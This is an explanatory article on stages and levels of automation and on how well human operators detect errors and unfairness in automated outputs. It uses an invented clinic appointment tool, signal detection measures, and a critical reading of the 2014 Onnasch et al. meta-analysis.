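# Levels of automation and people's ability to detect errors and ethical problems in automated outputs

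## What are stages and levels of automation?

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. Most machines take over only part of a job and leave a person to monitor the machine, correct it or finish the work. For example, a pilot supervises an autopilot, and an office manager approves a rota that software has drafted. The *operator* is the person who uses, supervises or reviews an automated system and can act on its output. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long suspected a *routine-failure trade-off*, in which more automation improves results when the machine works as intended but worsens them when it breaks down or is wrong.

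Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that legislation and ethical guidelines around the world now call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. They argue that such oversight works only if the overseers reliably detect errors. To test whether more automation makes errors harder to detect, we first need a way to tell which of two systems is more automated.

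### Ten levels

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. The scale grades the ways a person and a computer can divide a decision. The table paraphrases its ten levels as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens presented them in 2000, and shows what the operator still does at each level.

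| Level | What the computer does | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decide and act unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose from the few and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Take the suggestion or leave it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a limited time for a veto | Veto in time |
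| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Try to undo the action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator on request | Ask, then try to undo |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator if its own rules call for it | React to whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

If a distracted operator doesn't respond, the system waits at level 5 but goes ahead with every action at level 6.

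Sheridan was an early critic of the scale, remarking in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes the remark in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and adds his own objection that a single scale from human to computer allows more automation only by reducing human control. Shneiderman would put automation and control on separate axes and aim for high levels of both. This objection has some merit, since software can draft a month's rota in a second and still let the manager move any shift to another day.

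But an operator who can change an output may not know that it needs changing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats intervention and monitoring as separate requirements. *Intervention* covers the opportunity, ability and resources to stop, override or modify what a system does. *Monitoring* covers awareness of what the system is doing, the risks involved and the available interventions.

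(The six levels of driving automation, which *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes, are a different scale. They run from 0 to 5 and grade a whole vehicle, so a "level 3" car has nothing to do with level 3 in the table.)

### Four stages, in a clinic

The ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting. They leave out the earlier work of finding the relevant facts and making sense of them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A machine can do a little or a lot of the work at each stage.

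The example from here on is an invented clinic where a receptionist, the operator, books appointments and some patients never turn up. The clinic can buy an appointment tool in four versions, each adding one stage to the previous version.

The simplest version helps the receptionist acquire information by searching the appointment records and highlighting likely no-shows, such as people who missed an earlier visit or never answered a reminder. She still reads the records, judges how likely each person is to come, decides what to do and makes the bookings. She can check nearly everything, including why a name is highlighted. She can also look through the names that aren't highlighted, which matters because she is least likely to hear about a mistake when the tool has left a name out.

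If the tool also automates analysis, it combines those facts into a risk score, such as 0.70 for Mr Adler's appointment on Thursday at 9.20. The receptionist no longer weighs the facts, but she still decides whether to phone him, book a second patient into the same slot or do nothing. If the screen shows the record behind the score, she can compare the two, but she can hardly redo the calculation. She may know things that the calculation leaves out, such as that Mr Adler's daughter has started driving him.

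The version that selects actions proposes a whole schedule, with a second patient in Mr Adler's slot. The receptionist accepts, edits or rejects the draft and then publishes the schedule herself. She can see gaps and clashes at a glance, but the tool's reasons and the alternatives it discarded are harder to find. To judge whether the double booking at 9.20 is a good idea, she has to check the score and then the records behind it, which repeats the work the clinic bought the tool to save.

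The final version publishes the schedule at 6 p.m. unless the receptionist vetoes it, then texts every patient. This automates carrying out the action, at level 6 of the scale above. Until six, she can check everything she could check before, but now she has a deadline. After six, an *override* (a decision to reject or change an automated output) means calling patients to withdraw appointment times they have already planned their day around.

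Each stage has its own levels of automation. A tool that highlights thirty names in a list of two hundred automates the search only a little, whereas one that hides the other hundred and seventy automates it much more and prevents the receptionist from noticing who is missing. The stages are largely independent. The clinic could let the tool score every patient and then draw up the schedule by hand, or have the receptionist mark the doubtful patients and leave the schedule to the tool.

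### Degree of automation

*Degree of automation* merges stages and levels into one ranking. It rests on three postulates, all of which assume that nothing else differs between the systems:

1. A higher level at a given stage is more automation.
2. A later stage is more automation.
3. Consequently, higher levels together with a greater number of automated stages are more automation.

We can write each system as four numbers, one for each stage, where 0 means manual work, 1 means a low level of automation and 2 means a high level. The clinic's four versions become (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Each version has a higher number than the one before it at one stage and the same numbers at the others, so the four are clearly ordered from least to most automated.

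Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked as more or less automated overall. For example, a sorting tool might hide every patient it classes as safe, label the rest "will not attend" with no score or reasons, and leave the schedule entirely to the receptionist (2, 2, 0, 0). A drafting tool might highlight some names, show rough scores that the receptionist can correct, and offer her a few draft schedules to choose from (1, 1, 1, 0). The sorting tool has higher levels of automation in the first two stages, but the drafting tool also automates part of the third.

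The postulates don't rank sorting against drafting, and adding up the levels doesn't settle the order either, because a 2 here means only "more than 1". The sums are 4 for sorting and 3 for drafting, but replacing each 2 with 1.2 keeps every level in the same order and changes the sums to 2.4 and 3, which puts drafting ahead. Ranking the two would require knowing how much analysing is worth how much choosing, and nobody has measured that.

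For the same reason, the ranks don't show how far apart the levels are. Going from scores to proposed schedules, for example, may change the receptionist's job far more than going from highlights to scores did.

### What can go wrong for the operator

As the tool does more, the receptionist handles less of the material herself, and the first thing she may lose is *situation awareness*, which is knowing what is happening in the task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, she might know that Thursday's list contains four double bookings, understand that those patients all depend on the same unreliable minibus, and foresee a packed waiting room if it runs on time. If she has only pressed "approve", she may not know any of this.

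*Complacency* is checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. After three good months, the receptionist opens one record in fifty, although the list includes people who need a blood test that week. A low rate of checking does not by itself show complacency, because one record in fifty might be sensible for a tool that almost never errs, on appointments that anyone can move. Complacency does not always lead to a mistake, and it can go unnoticed for years if no fault occurs.

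*Automation bias* is using a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. For example, the receptionist sees 0.70 next to Mr Adler's name and doesn't read the note underneath about his call yesterday to confirm. The European Union's AI Act uses the term a little differently. Under Article 14, people who oversee AI systems should remain aware of their tendency towards automation bias, which in the Act means overtrust in outputs, as Langer, Lazar and Baum explain. The definition here concerns behaviour rather than trust, which is an attitude. A receptionist can distrust the scores and still go by them because there is a queue at the desk.

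Two kinds of mistake may follow. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, Mrs Brandt's phone number has been dead since March, but the tool fails to highlight her, so the receptionist does not look and the slot stays empty. A *commission error* is following wrong automated advice. For example, the tool proposes giving Mr Adler's slot away, and the receptionist does so even though his confirmation is on file. Omission errors are the main danger with a tool that only highlights. A tool that proposes actions produces much more advice to follow, which creates more room for commission errors.

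### Accurate outputs that are still wrong

In Mr Adler's case the output was inaccurate, since the tool predicted that he would stay away and he intended to come. In a different case, its scores are accurate. The tool gives each patient from a district with poor buses a score of 0.30, and over the year these patients miss 30 per cent of their visits. Because other patients have lower scores, the tool puts most of its double bookings in this district's slots, which keeps the doctors busy, as the clinic wanted. But patients from the district who do turn up often find someone else in their slot, and they wait longer than everybody else because of where they live.

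A receptionist who compares predictions with attendance will find nothing wrong here, however carefully she checks, because the output is accurate by that standard. To see a problem, she has to compare groups of patients and have some view of what the clinic owes them.

Langer and colleagues use "error" to cover both inaccuracy and unfairness, but they note that anyone who wants to study the detection of unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. It is not obvious who gets to choose it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) imagines a company that sells a system for selecting job interviewees and states minimum selection rates for minority groups in its technical documentation, in effect writing its own definition of fairness. The article leaves open whether that definition binds the person who oversees the system at the firm that uses it. It argues that if the correct outcome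 can shift in this way, it is very hard to establish that automation bias distorted an overseer's decision, and that for now only expert testimony could prove it.

One workable answer is to go by written rules. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes a way to test how well people work with AI. It counts a false alarm when a candidate holds, refuses or cancels something that breaks no written rule. The candidate should instead raise the matter with whoever has the authority to decide. This is reasonable for a test, since every candidate is graded by the same answer key. But a receptionist who vetoes the schedule on behalf of the bus passengers would be marked wrong, unless a written rule already prohibited what the schedule does to them.

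### Counting hits and false alarms

A receptionist who flags very few schedules as faulty may be unable to tell good ones from bad, or she may be able to but want to be nearly certain before flagging one. Signal detection theory, whose standard text Green and Swets wrote in 1966, separates these two possibilities.

The theory assumes that every output gives the operator some impression of wrongness, weaker or stronger. The strength of this impression varies among both sound and faulty outputs. In the basic model, each group forms a bell curve of the same width, with the faulty curve centred on a stronger impression. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines *sensitivity*, written d′, as the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the operator cannot tell faulty outputs from sound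 ones. The *response criterion*, c, is the strength of impression above which the operator calls an output faulty, so a higher c means that she needs stronger evidence to flag one.

Both quantities come from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of faulty outputs that the operator flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that she flags by mistake. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0. Then

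d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For a receptionist with a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, z(0.60) = 0.2533 and z(0.10) = −1.2816, so d′ = 1.53 and c = 0.51. The positive c means she leans towards letting outputs pass.

If 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, she catches 12 and misses 8. She also flags 98 of the 980 sound ones. Because faults are so rare, only 12 of her 110 flags, about one in nine, mark a real fault. Her overall accuracy is 89.4 per cent. Accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, because a colleague who never flagged anything would reach 98 per cent while catching no faults.

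The next table keeps her sensitivity at 1.53 and moves only the criterion, with counts to the nearest whole output.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught (of 20) | Faults missed | Sound outputs flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 16 | 4 | 217 |
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 12 | 8 | 98 |
| 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 8 | 12 | 38 |

She has not become better at seeing faults in the top row. She catches four more, but she also raises 119 more false alarms.

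Which row is best depends on how rare faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula. The operator should flag an output when her evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one, where

β* = (share of sound outputs ÷ share of faulty outputs) × (value of passing a sound output + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

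In the clinic the first ratio is 980 ÷ 20 = 49. If the stakes are equal for faulty and sound outputs, β* is also 49, and a receptionist with a d′ of 1.53 should flag so rarely that she would catch, on average, fewer than one of the 20 faults. Her actual criterion of 0.51 corresponds to a β of about 2.2. This criterion is right if the stakes are about 22 times higher for a faulty output than for a sound one, which is easy to believe for a cancer patient's appointment but less so for a routine eye test. Letting most outputs pass can therefore be good judgement, but deciding whether it is requires a numerical estimate of the stakes.

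Sensitivity (d′) depends on both the operator and her screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes monitoring as a search for cues, and addresses both whether the cues are accessible, observable and timely and whether the overseer can notice them. If the clinic's next software update hides the patient record behind the score, d′ may well fall even though the receptionist hasn't changed.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that a tool can change which mistakes people make while their total score looks the same, which is why it is useful to measure d′ and c separately. In the experiment, 290 people in Britain judged whether a given theme was present in sets of sixteen words. Some worked alone. Others received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, either bare, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other readings. A further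 group got help with exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people who worked alone, those with a bare recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also got an explanation had one 0.34 lower, which means that they needed less evidence to declare a theme present. The group that got only help with exploring the evidence had a criterion close to that of people who worked alone, but took 48.5 seconds over a decision, against 28.9 with a bare recommendation. The signal in this task was a theme rather than a faulty output, so the numbers do not carry over to the clinic.

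The formulas work poorly when there are few faults. An operator who catches all five of five planted faults has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, which changes the hit rate from 5/5 to 5.5/6, or 0.92, but any estimate from so few faults is rough.

How well a person appears to detect faults also depends on what counts as a fault. The receptionist had 12 hits, 8 misses and 98 false alarms. Suppose the clinic adopts a stricter standard of fairness under which 30 more outputs count as faulty. If all 30 were among her false alarms, she has now caught 42 faults out of 50. Her hit rate rises from 0.60 to 0.84 and her d′ from 1.53 to 2.46, although her decisions have not changed. If she had instead let all 30 pass, she has caught 12 out of 50, and her hit rate falls to 0.24.

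## What did the 2014 meta-analysis find?

Some experiments found the routine-failure trade-off, others did not, and a few suggested that a moderate amount of automation was best. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, therefore combined the results of 18 experiments. They called the trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

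The 2014 meta-analysis concluded that the data "fairly conclusively confirm" that more automation tends to improve routine performance but make failures worse. That is fair for routine performance, but the evidence that failures get worse is thinner. It also comes mostly from people taking over from a machine that has stopped, which is a different task from noticing that a running machine has made a mistake.

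### Choosing and scoring the studies

The team searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for unpublished technical reports. A study qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant outcome. None of the 18 qualifying studies compared a higher level of automation at an early stage with a lower level at a later stage, so the team could rank the systems within each study from least to most automated, starting at 1. Manual work, where a study included it, got rank 0.

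Most meta-analyses average effect sizes, which express how large a difference is in standard units. Onnasch and colleagues did not, because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes and requiring them would have excluded many studies. The team also needed to know whether performance rose or fell with each step up in automation. Effect sizes estimated from the published test statistics would not have shown this for studies with three or more conditions, because the usual statistic (an F ratio) then reflects only how much the conditions differ.

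So they ranked performance as well. If two systems in a study differed significantly (p < 0.05), the better one got the higher rank, and if they did not, the two shared a rank. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, which runs from −1 to +1. It works by comparing the systems two at a time:

τ = (C − D) ÷ √(N × (N − T))

Of the N pairs, the more automated system did better in C, did worse in D, and tied in T.

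Suppose researchers test three versions of the clinic's appointment tool, one that scores patients, one that drafts schedules and one that publishes them. The publishing version leaves significantly fewer empty slots than the other two, which don't differ significantly from each other. Among the three possible pairs, the more automated version does better in two and ties in the third, so τ = 2 ÷ √(3 × 2) = 0.816. τ would be the same whether the publishing version left one fewer empty slot a week or fifty fewer.

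The same formula gives the following values for some other simple outcomes.

| What the study found | τ |
|---|---|
| Two systems: the more automated one did better | 1 |
| Three systems: the most automated one did best, the other two tied | 0.816 |
| Manual work and three aids: the most automated aid did best, the other two tied, manual work did worst | 0.913 |
| Manual work and three aids: the aids tied, and all beat manual work | 0.707 |
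| Three systems: the middle one did best, the other two tied | 0 |

A study that compares two systems can only produce a correlation of −1, 0 or 1, so even a modest difference between two aids counts as a perfect correlation. A study can also produce a correlation of 0.707 when going from a little automation to a lot made no difference, as long as any aid was better than none.

Finally, the team averaged the taus for each outcome, counting every study equally, and used one-tailed t tests to check whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

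### The averages

Onnasch and colleagues sorted the studies' measurements into six groups. In the table, "primary task" means the job that the automation helped with. A "secondary task" is a side job, such as clicking on an icon whenever it appears, used to measure how much attention the operator has to spare. The last column was recalculated from the published t values.

| Outcome | Studies | Mean τ | One-tailed p, as published | Two-tailed p |
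|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Primary task, after return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 | 0.08 |
| Secondary task, after return to manual control | 3 | 0 | none | none |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 | 0.23 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 | 0.10 |

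The first row is solid. Twelve of the 16 studies had a positive tau, three had zero and one had a negative tau.

For return to manual control, just five of the nine taus were negative, the direction the trade-off predicts. Those five ranged from −0.33 to −1. Of the other four, two were zero, one was 0.03 and one was +0.33.

Workload is messier. In six studies, operators with more automation reported less workload. In four there was no difference, and in two they reported considerably more. The published p value also looks like a slip. A t of −1.284 from 12 studies corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11, twice the printed figure, so there is little here to show that more automation lightens the load. (There is a second slip in the article's text, which gives the tau for routine secondary tasks as +0.03. The article's table has 0.291, which is the correct average. Five of the eight studies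 behind it found no relation.)

Situation awareness fell with more automation in five studies, showed no relation to it in four and rose in two. The average result is borderline at the 5 per cent level in a one-tailed test, with a t value of −1.809 against a threshold of −1.812 for 11 studies.

### What counted as a failure

In this meta-analysis, "failure performance" refers only to how well operators did the primary task by hand after automation that had been working broke down completely. In the clinic, this would be how well the receptionist builds Thursday's schedule from the paper records when the appointment software will not start. She may be slow and out of practice, but she does not have to detect anything, because she can see from the blank screen that the software has failed.

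For oversight, the more important case is when the tool runs normally but wrongly proposes giving away Mr Adler's slot. Onnasch and colleagues classed mistakes of this kind, omission and commission errors, under situation awareness rather than failure performance, together with questionnaires on what operators knew about the system. They reasoned that someone who follows wrong advice has not realised that the automation is wrong. This is a reasonable guess about the cause, but it means that one of the weaker averages combines the evidence on error detection with other measures.

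### The step from analysis to action

The article's most influential claim is that the trouble starts when automation goes beyond analysing information and helps to select an action. Onnasch and colleagues inferred this critical boundary from the six studies in which the less automated system only helped people understand the situation and the more automated one also helped to choose or carry out an action. In these studies, the mean tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual control, compared with +0.51 and −0.34 overall. Their explanation is that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of what is going on, much as people remember words better if they came up with the words themselves.

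A correlation of −0.90 is startling, but it rests on two experiments. Of the six studies, four have no result for return to manual control in the article's table, among them Cummings and Mitchell's 2007 study of operators scheduling several drones. The two that do are Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, with a tau of −0.816, and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, with −1. Both come from the same laboratory in Berlin and used the same simulator, and two of the people who ran them also wrote the meta-analysis. (The routine figure is a little off as well, though harmlessly. The six entries in the table average 0.74.)

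The simulator imitates the life-support system of a space capsule. It runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a valve leaking or sticking open. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to identify the fault and send the right repair order. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator keeps the oxygen and pressure steady by hand. Operators can check any diagnosis by clicking on the relevant gauges, which each stay visible for ten seconds.

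For the 2012 experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. A second had an aid that diagnosed each fault. A third had an aid that also listed the right actions, and a fourth had one that carried out those actions as soon as the student approved. The students completed five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aids ran in the three between.

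When the aids worked, the three groups that had them identified almost every fault correctly, compared with 91 per cent in the manual group. The aid that acted helped most. Students using it chose the correct repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with a little over 28 seconds for each of the other two, although all three aids offered the same diagnoses. Oxygen was out of range for 103 seconds with the aid that acted, 138 with the one that listed actions and 143 with the one that only diagnosed.

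In the fifth block, students from all three groups could still diagnose faults as well as before, and did so faster than in the first block. The only skill that declined was keeping the oxygen steady. Students who had used the acting aid were slightly worse at this than in the first block, while those who had used either of the less automated aids had improved. The difference was statistically significant when Manzey and colleagues combined the two less automated groups and compared them with the third (p < 0.05), though they describe the effect as weak.

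This result does not fit the meta-analysis's boundary between analysis and action selection. The aid that listed actions already supported action selection, but its users showed no measurable loss. The loss appeared only when the machine also carried out the actions. This makes sense, because those students had stopped practising the manual part of the job. According to Manzey and colleagues, people in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also had trouble returning to manual control mainly after using automation that implemented actions for them.

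The 2011 experiment can't show where the boundary lies, because it left out the intermediate aid. Reichenbach and colleagues gave 16 students an aid that only diagnosed faults and 16 an aid that also acted on them. Every student did one session by day and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Students with the acting aid identified faults as quickly when tired as when rested. But when they had to go back to manual control, they did considerably worse at night than by day, while students whose aid only diagnosed did not. The statistical support for this pattern is borderline, with p values of 0.05 for speed of diagnosis and just under 0.09 for keeping the oxygen in range. So the perfect −1 in the meta-analysis seems to come from a borderline result in people who had missed a night's sleep.

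Anyone who cites the critical boundary as a reason to let software analyse but not recommend is therefore relying on evidence that doesn't separate the effects of recommending from those of acting. Recommendations could still plausibly do harm, but these two experiments don't show that they worsen performance when people return to manual control.

### Noticing wrong advice

Both experiments also tested error detection directly. At the end of the fourth block, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time, and the gauges clearly contradicted it. The students had been warned that the aid was not perfect and told to check it.

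In the 2012 experiment, 6 of the 14 students with the diagnosing aid followed its wrong diagnosis, as did 7 of the 14 whose aid also listed actions and 5 of the 14 whose aid also acted. Students with the most automated aid made the fewest errors, but the differences are well within chance. In the manual group, 13 of the 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aids did a great deal of harm here, but the harm did not increase with the level of automation.

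Onnasch and colleagues nevertheless give this experiment a tau of −0.707 for situation awareness and count it among the studies that suggest a loss with increasing automation. The formula produces exactly this value when three aids tie and all do worse than manual work. The result therefore seems to reflect the difference between some automation and none, although the question was about the difference between more automation and less.

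In the 2011 experiment, the degree of automation again made no difference to how many people followed the wrong diagnosis, and the meta-analysis records the effect as zero. Surprisingly, tired students were less likely to follow it. Only 1 of the 16 students who met the wrong diagnosis at night followed it, compared with 7 of the 16 who met it by day. Tired students also looked at more of the gauges needed to check a diagnosis (97 per cent, against 92 by day), perhaps because they knew they needed to be more careful.

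Two other experiments, both described by Manzey and colleagues, do suggest that people are worse at rejecting bad advice from a more automated aid. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots in a simulator an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots did worse with wrong information from the aid than with no aid, and the harm was larger when the aid recommended what to do than when it only described the icing. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found something similar in a simulated military task, where wrong advice did the most damage when the aid named a single best decision. These studies are among the best evidence for the boundary between analysis and action selection, at least for error detection. The meta-analysis has no entry for either under situation awareness, and it used them almost entirely for what happened when the automation was right.

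So the experiments conflict. One possible reason is that all three Berlin aids displayed a diagnosis, and the error was in the diagnosis. A student who believed it would make the wrong repair with any of them. The ice aid that only described the problem left the pilots to decide what to do, which may have given them another chance to notice that something was wrong.

In the Berlin group's 2012 experiment, 7 of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the necessary gauges. The other 11 had opened every gauge they needed. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each gauge once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on at their normal pace.

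Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why, with 88 students and only the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the gauges had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and five of them had opened all the necessary gauges. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of the four reported a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the gauge had shown a much lower one. The researchers call this looking without seeing. This is a problem for measuring oversight by logging clicks, since a log would show that these students had done their checks.

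The same experiment tested whether seeing the aid fail helps people catch a later error. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these 44, 2 accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses until then.

### How much weight the averages can bear

The averages for return to manual control and situation awareness are not significant at the usual 5 per cent level in a two-tailed test. Onnasch and colleagues had a reason to use one-tailed tests, because they had predicted the direction of the effects. But two-tailed tests would have been safer, because a result in the opposite direction was a real possibility. Lorenz and colleagues had reported in 2002 that people returned to manual control more successfully after using the more automated of two aids, apparently because they had spent longer checking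 its diagnoses.

The averages also depend heavily on a few studies. Without the two Berlin experiments, the mean tau for return to manual control shrinks from −0.34 to −0.17, and the one-tailed p value rises to about 0.14. For situation awareness, the most extreme entry is a −1 from a then-unpublished study of robotic-arm control. Li and Wickens, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, had also helped to write that study. Without it, the mean shrinks from −0.29 to −0.22, with a one-tailed p of 0.10. Including one's own work is not improper, and removing the most supportive studies will weaken any average, but a finding that many people treat as settled should be less sensitive to their removal.

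Of the 18 studies, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts. Onnasch and colleagues report that expertise did not change the pattern, but three or four studies are too few to tell. They also found no effect of the number of side tasks or of how clearly the display showed what the automation was doing, but they warn that their analysis had little power to detect one. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the results apply to complex workplaces at all and question whether the ranking method supports conclusions about performance.

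Other limits can make the effects of automation look smaller than they are. Onnasch and colleagues point out that treating every non-significant difference as a tie hides real effects that a small experiment could not detect. Laboratory studies are also short. The students in Berlin used their aid for two hours before they had to manage without it, whereas an operator at work may lose a skill over months or years. For this reason, Manzey and colleagues suspect that their experiment understates the real loss of skill.

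People who have relied on more automation are probably worse at taking over by hand, especially if the machine has been carrying out the actions. The meta-analysis provides much weaker evidence that error detection gets steadily worse as automation increases.

### Is a medium amount of automation best?

Before the meta-analysis, designers were often advised to automate to a medium degree. This advice drew heavily on Endsley and Kiris (1995), who studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives the kind of advice a human specialist would. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions than they otherwise would have, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the operator had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working on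 the problem to passively receiving answers. If so, a system that leaves some of the thinking to the operator should provide much of the benefit of automation with fewer of these problems.

Onnasch and colleagues doubt that such a sweet spot exists, because they think each increase in automation adds some risk when people have to take over. Instead of the general advice, they recommend that operators keep some role in both choosing and carrying out actions when manual takeover is a serious concern.

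The specific advice is sensible, but Onnasch and colleagues' method can't rule out that a middle level of automation is best. As the table of taus above shows, a study in which the middle system did best and the other two tied would score 0, the same as a study in which nothing made any difference. Ranks also can't show whether failure performance declines steadily or barely changes at first and then drops sharply. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine the shape of the curve. They describe a case in which failure performance holds up until automation is quite high, and say that the right choice would then be the level just before performance drops. Their claim about a critical boundary implies a curve of roughly this kind.

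Some of the same researchers have recommended medium automation elsewhere. Manzey and colleagues suggest the aid that listed actions as a compromise between benefits and drawbacks. Li, Wickens and colleagues later published the robotic-arm study, which had 36 participants, as *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*. While the automation worked, participants performed better and reported less workload with each later stage, but their performance suffered severely when it failed. Li and colleagues conclude that a medium stage "seems preferable".

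The aid that Manzey and colleagues call medium, however, already selects actions, which puts it on the risky side of the boundary in the meta-analysis. Its users kept their manual skills, but they identified faults no faster than students with the simpler aid and were hardly better at keeping the oxygen in range. In that experiment, the largest benefit and the only loss of manual skill both came with the last step, when the aid began to carry out actions itself.

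Onnasch and colleagues note that whether to take such a step depends on how often the automation fails and how serious the failures are. Suppose the clinic's publishing tool saves the receptionist 20 minutes on a normal day compared with the drafting tool, but adds five hours of work on a day when it breaks down. She saves time overall if it breaks down on fewer than one day in 16. A tau of −0.34 doesn't show whether a breakdown would add five hours or five minutes.

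## Why do people check automated output less?

In the Berlin group's 2012 experiment, between a third and a half of the students with an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis, while nearly everyone who worked by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly. The share who accepted it did not clearly depend on how much the aid did, so an explanation has to start with what changes when people have any help at all.

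### Other work competes for attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In a simple flight simulation, 40 participants did the tracking (keeping a moving target aligned) and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

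For some participants, an automated routine detected the same share of malfunctions, either high or low, throughout four 30-minute sessions. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine had a changing rate.

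When participants had only to monitor the automated routine, they detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. This suggests that dullness alone does not explain the missed failures. Participants could see the failures but apparently stopped looking for them when they had other tasks. A clinic that tests how its receptionist checks a draft schedule in a quiet room, with no other work, may therefore learn little about how she checks it when the phone is ringing.

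It is less clear why people stay alert when a machine's reliability varies. They may learn how closely they need to watch it and stop adjusting once it seems predictable. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model, built from simple units that learn from experience, that reproduces both complacency and the benefit of variable reliability. A simple learning process could therefore be enough to produce the effect, though this doesn't prove that people learn in the same way.

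### Quiet months lead to fewer checks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping phenomena and that attention is central to both. Their model describes a loop, which in the clinic would go roughly like this:

1. The tool, the person and the situation together affect how inclined the receptionist is to rely on the tool. A good track record, a general faith in computers and a full waiting room all make her more inclined to.
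2. Other work draws her attention away from the records behind the tool's output. She opens fewer of them, or opens them without taking much in.
3. If the output is right, nothing bad happens and she has saved time, so she is a little more inclined to rely on the tool tomorrow.
4. If the output is wrong, she may miss a problem or follow bad advice. If she finds out, she trusts the tool less and checks more.

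With a good tool, step 3 happens far more often than step 4. An unnoticed error also has the same effect as a success, because the receptionist can't tell them apart.

In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, some of the students used an automated diagnostic aid for two hours, and half of them saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Their trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed high for the whole session. They opened 97.4 per cent of the gauges needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for students who had not yet seen the aid fail.

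The evidence that success makes people careless is weaker than the evidence that a single failure makes them careful. Among students whose aid was always right, trust rose during the first three half-hour blocks, but checking did not fall significantly. Students who had seen a longer run of correct diagnoses were also no more likely to accept the first wrong one. After 20 correct diagnoses, 3 of 22 students accepted it, compared with 6 of 22 after only five. In the first experiment, students did open fewer gauges over time, but they cut back only on gauges that were useful but not essential. The researchers acknowledge that two hours in a laboratory may be too short for carelessness to develop.

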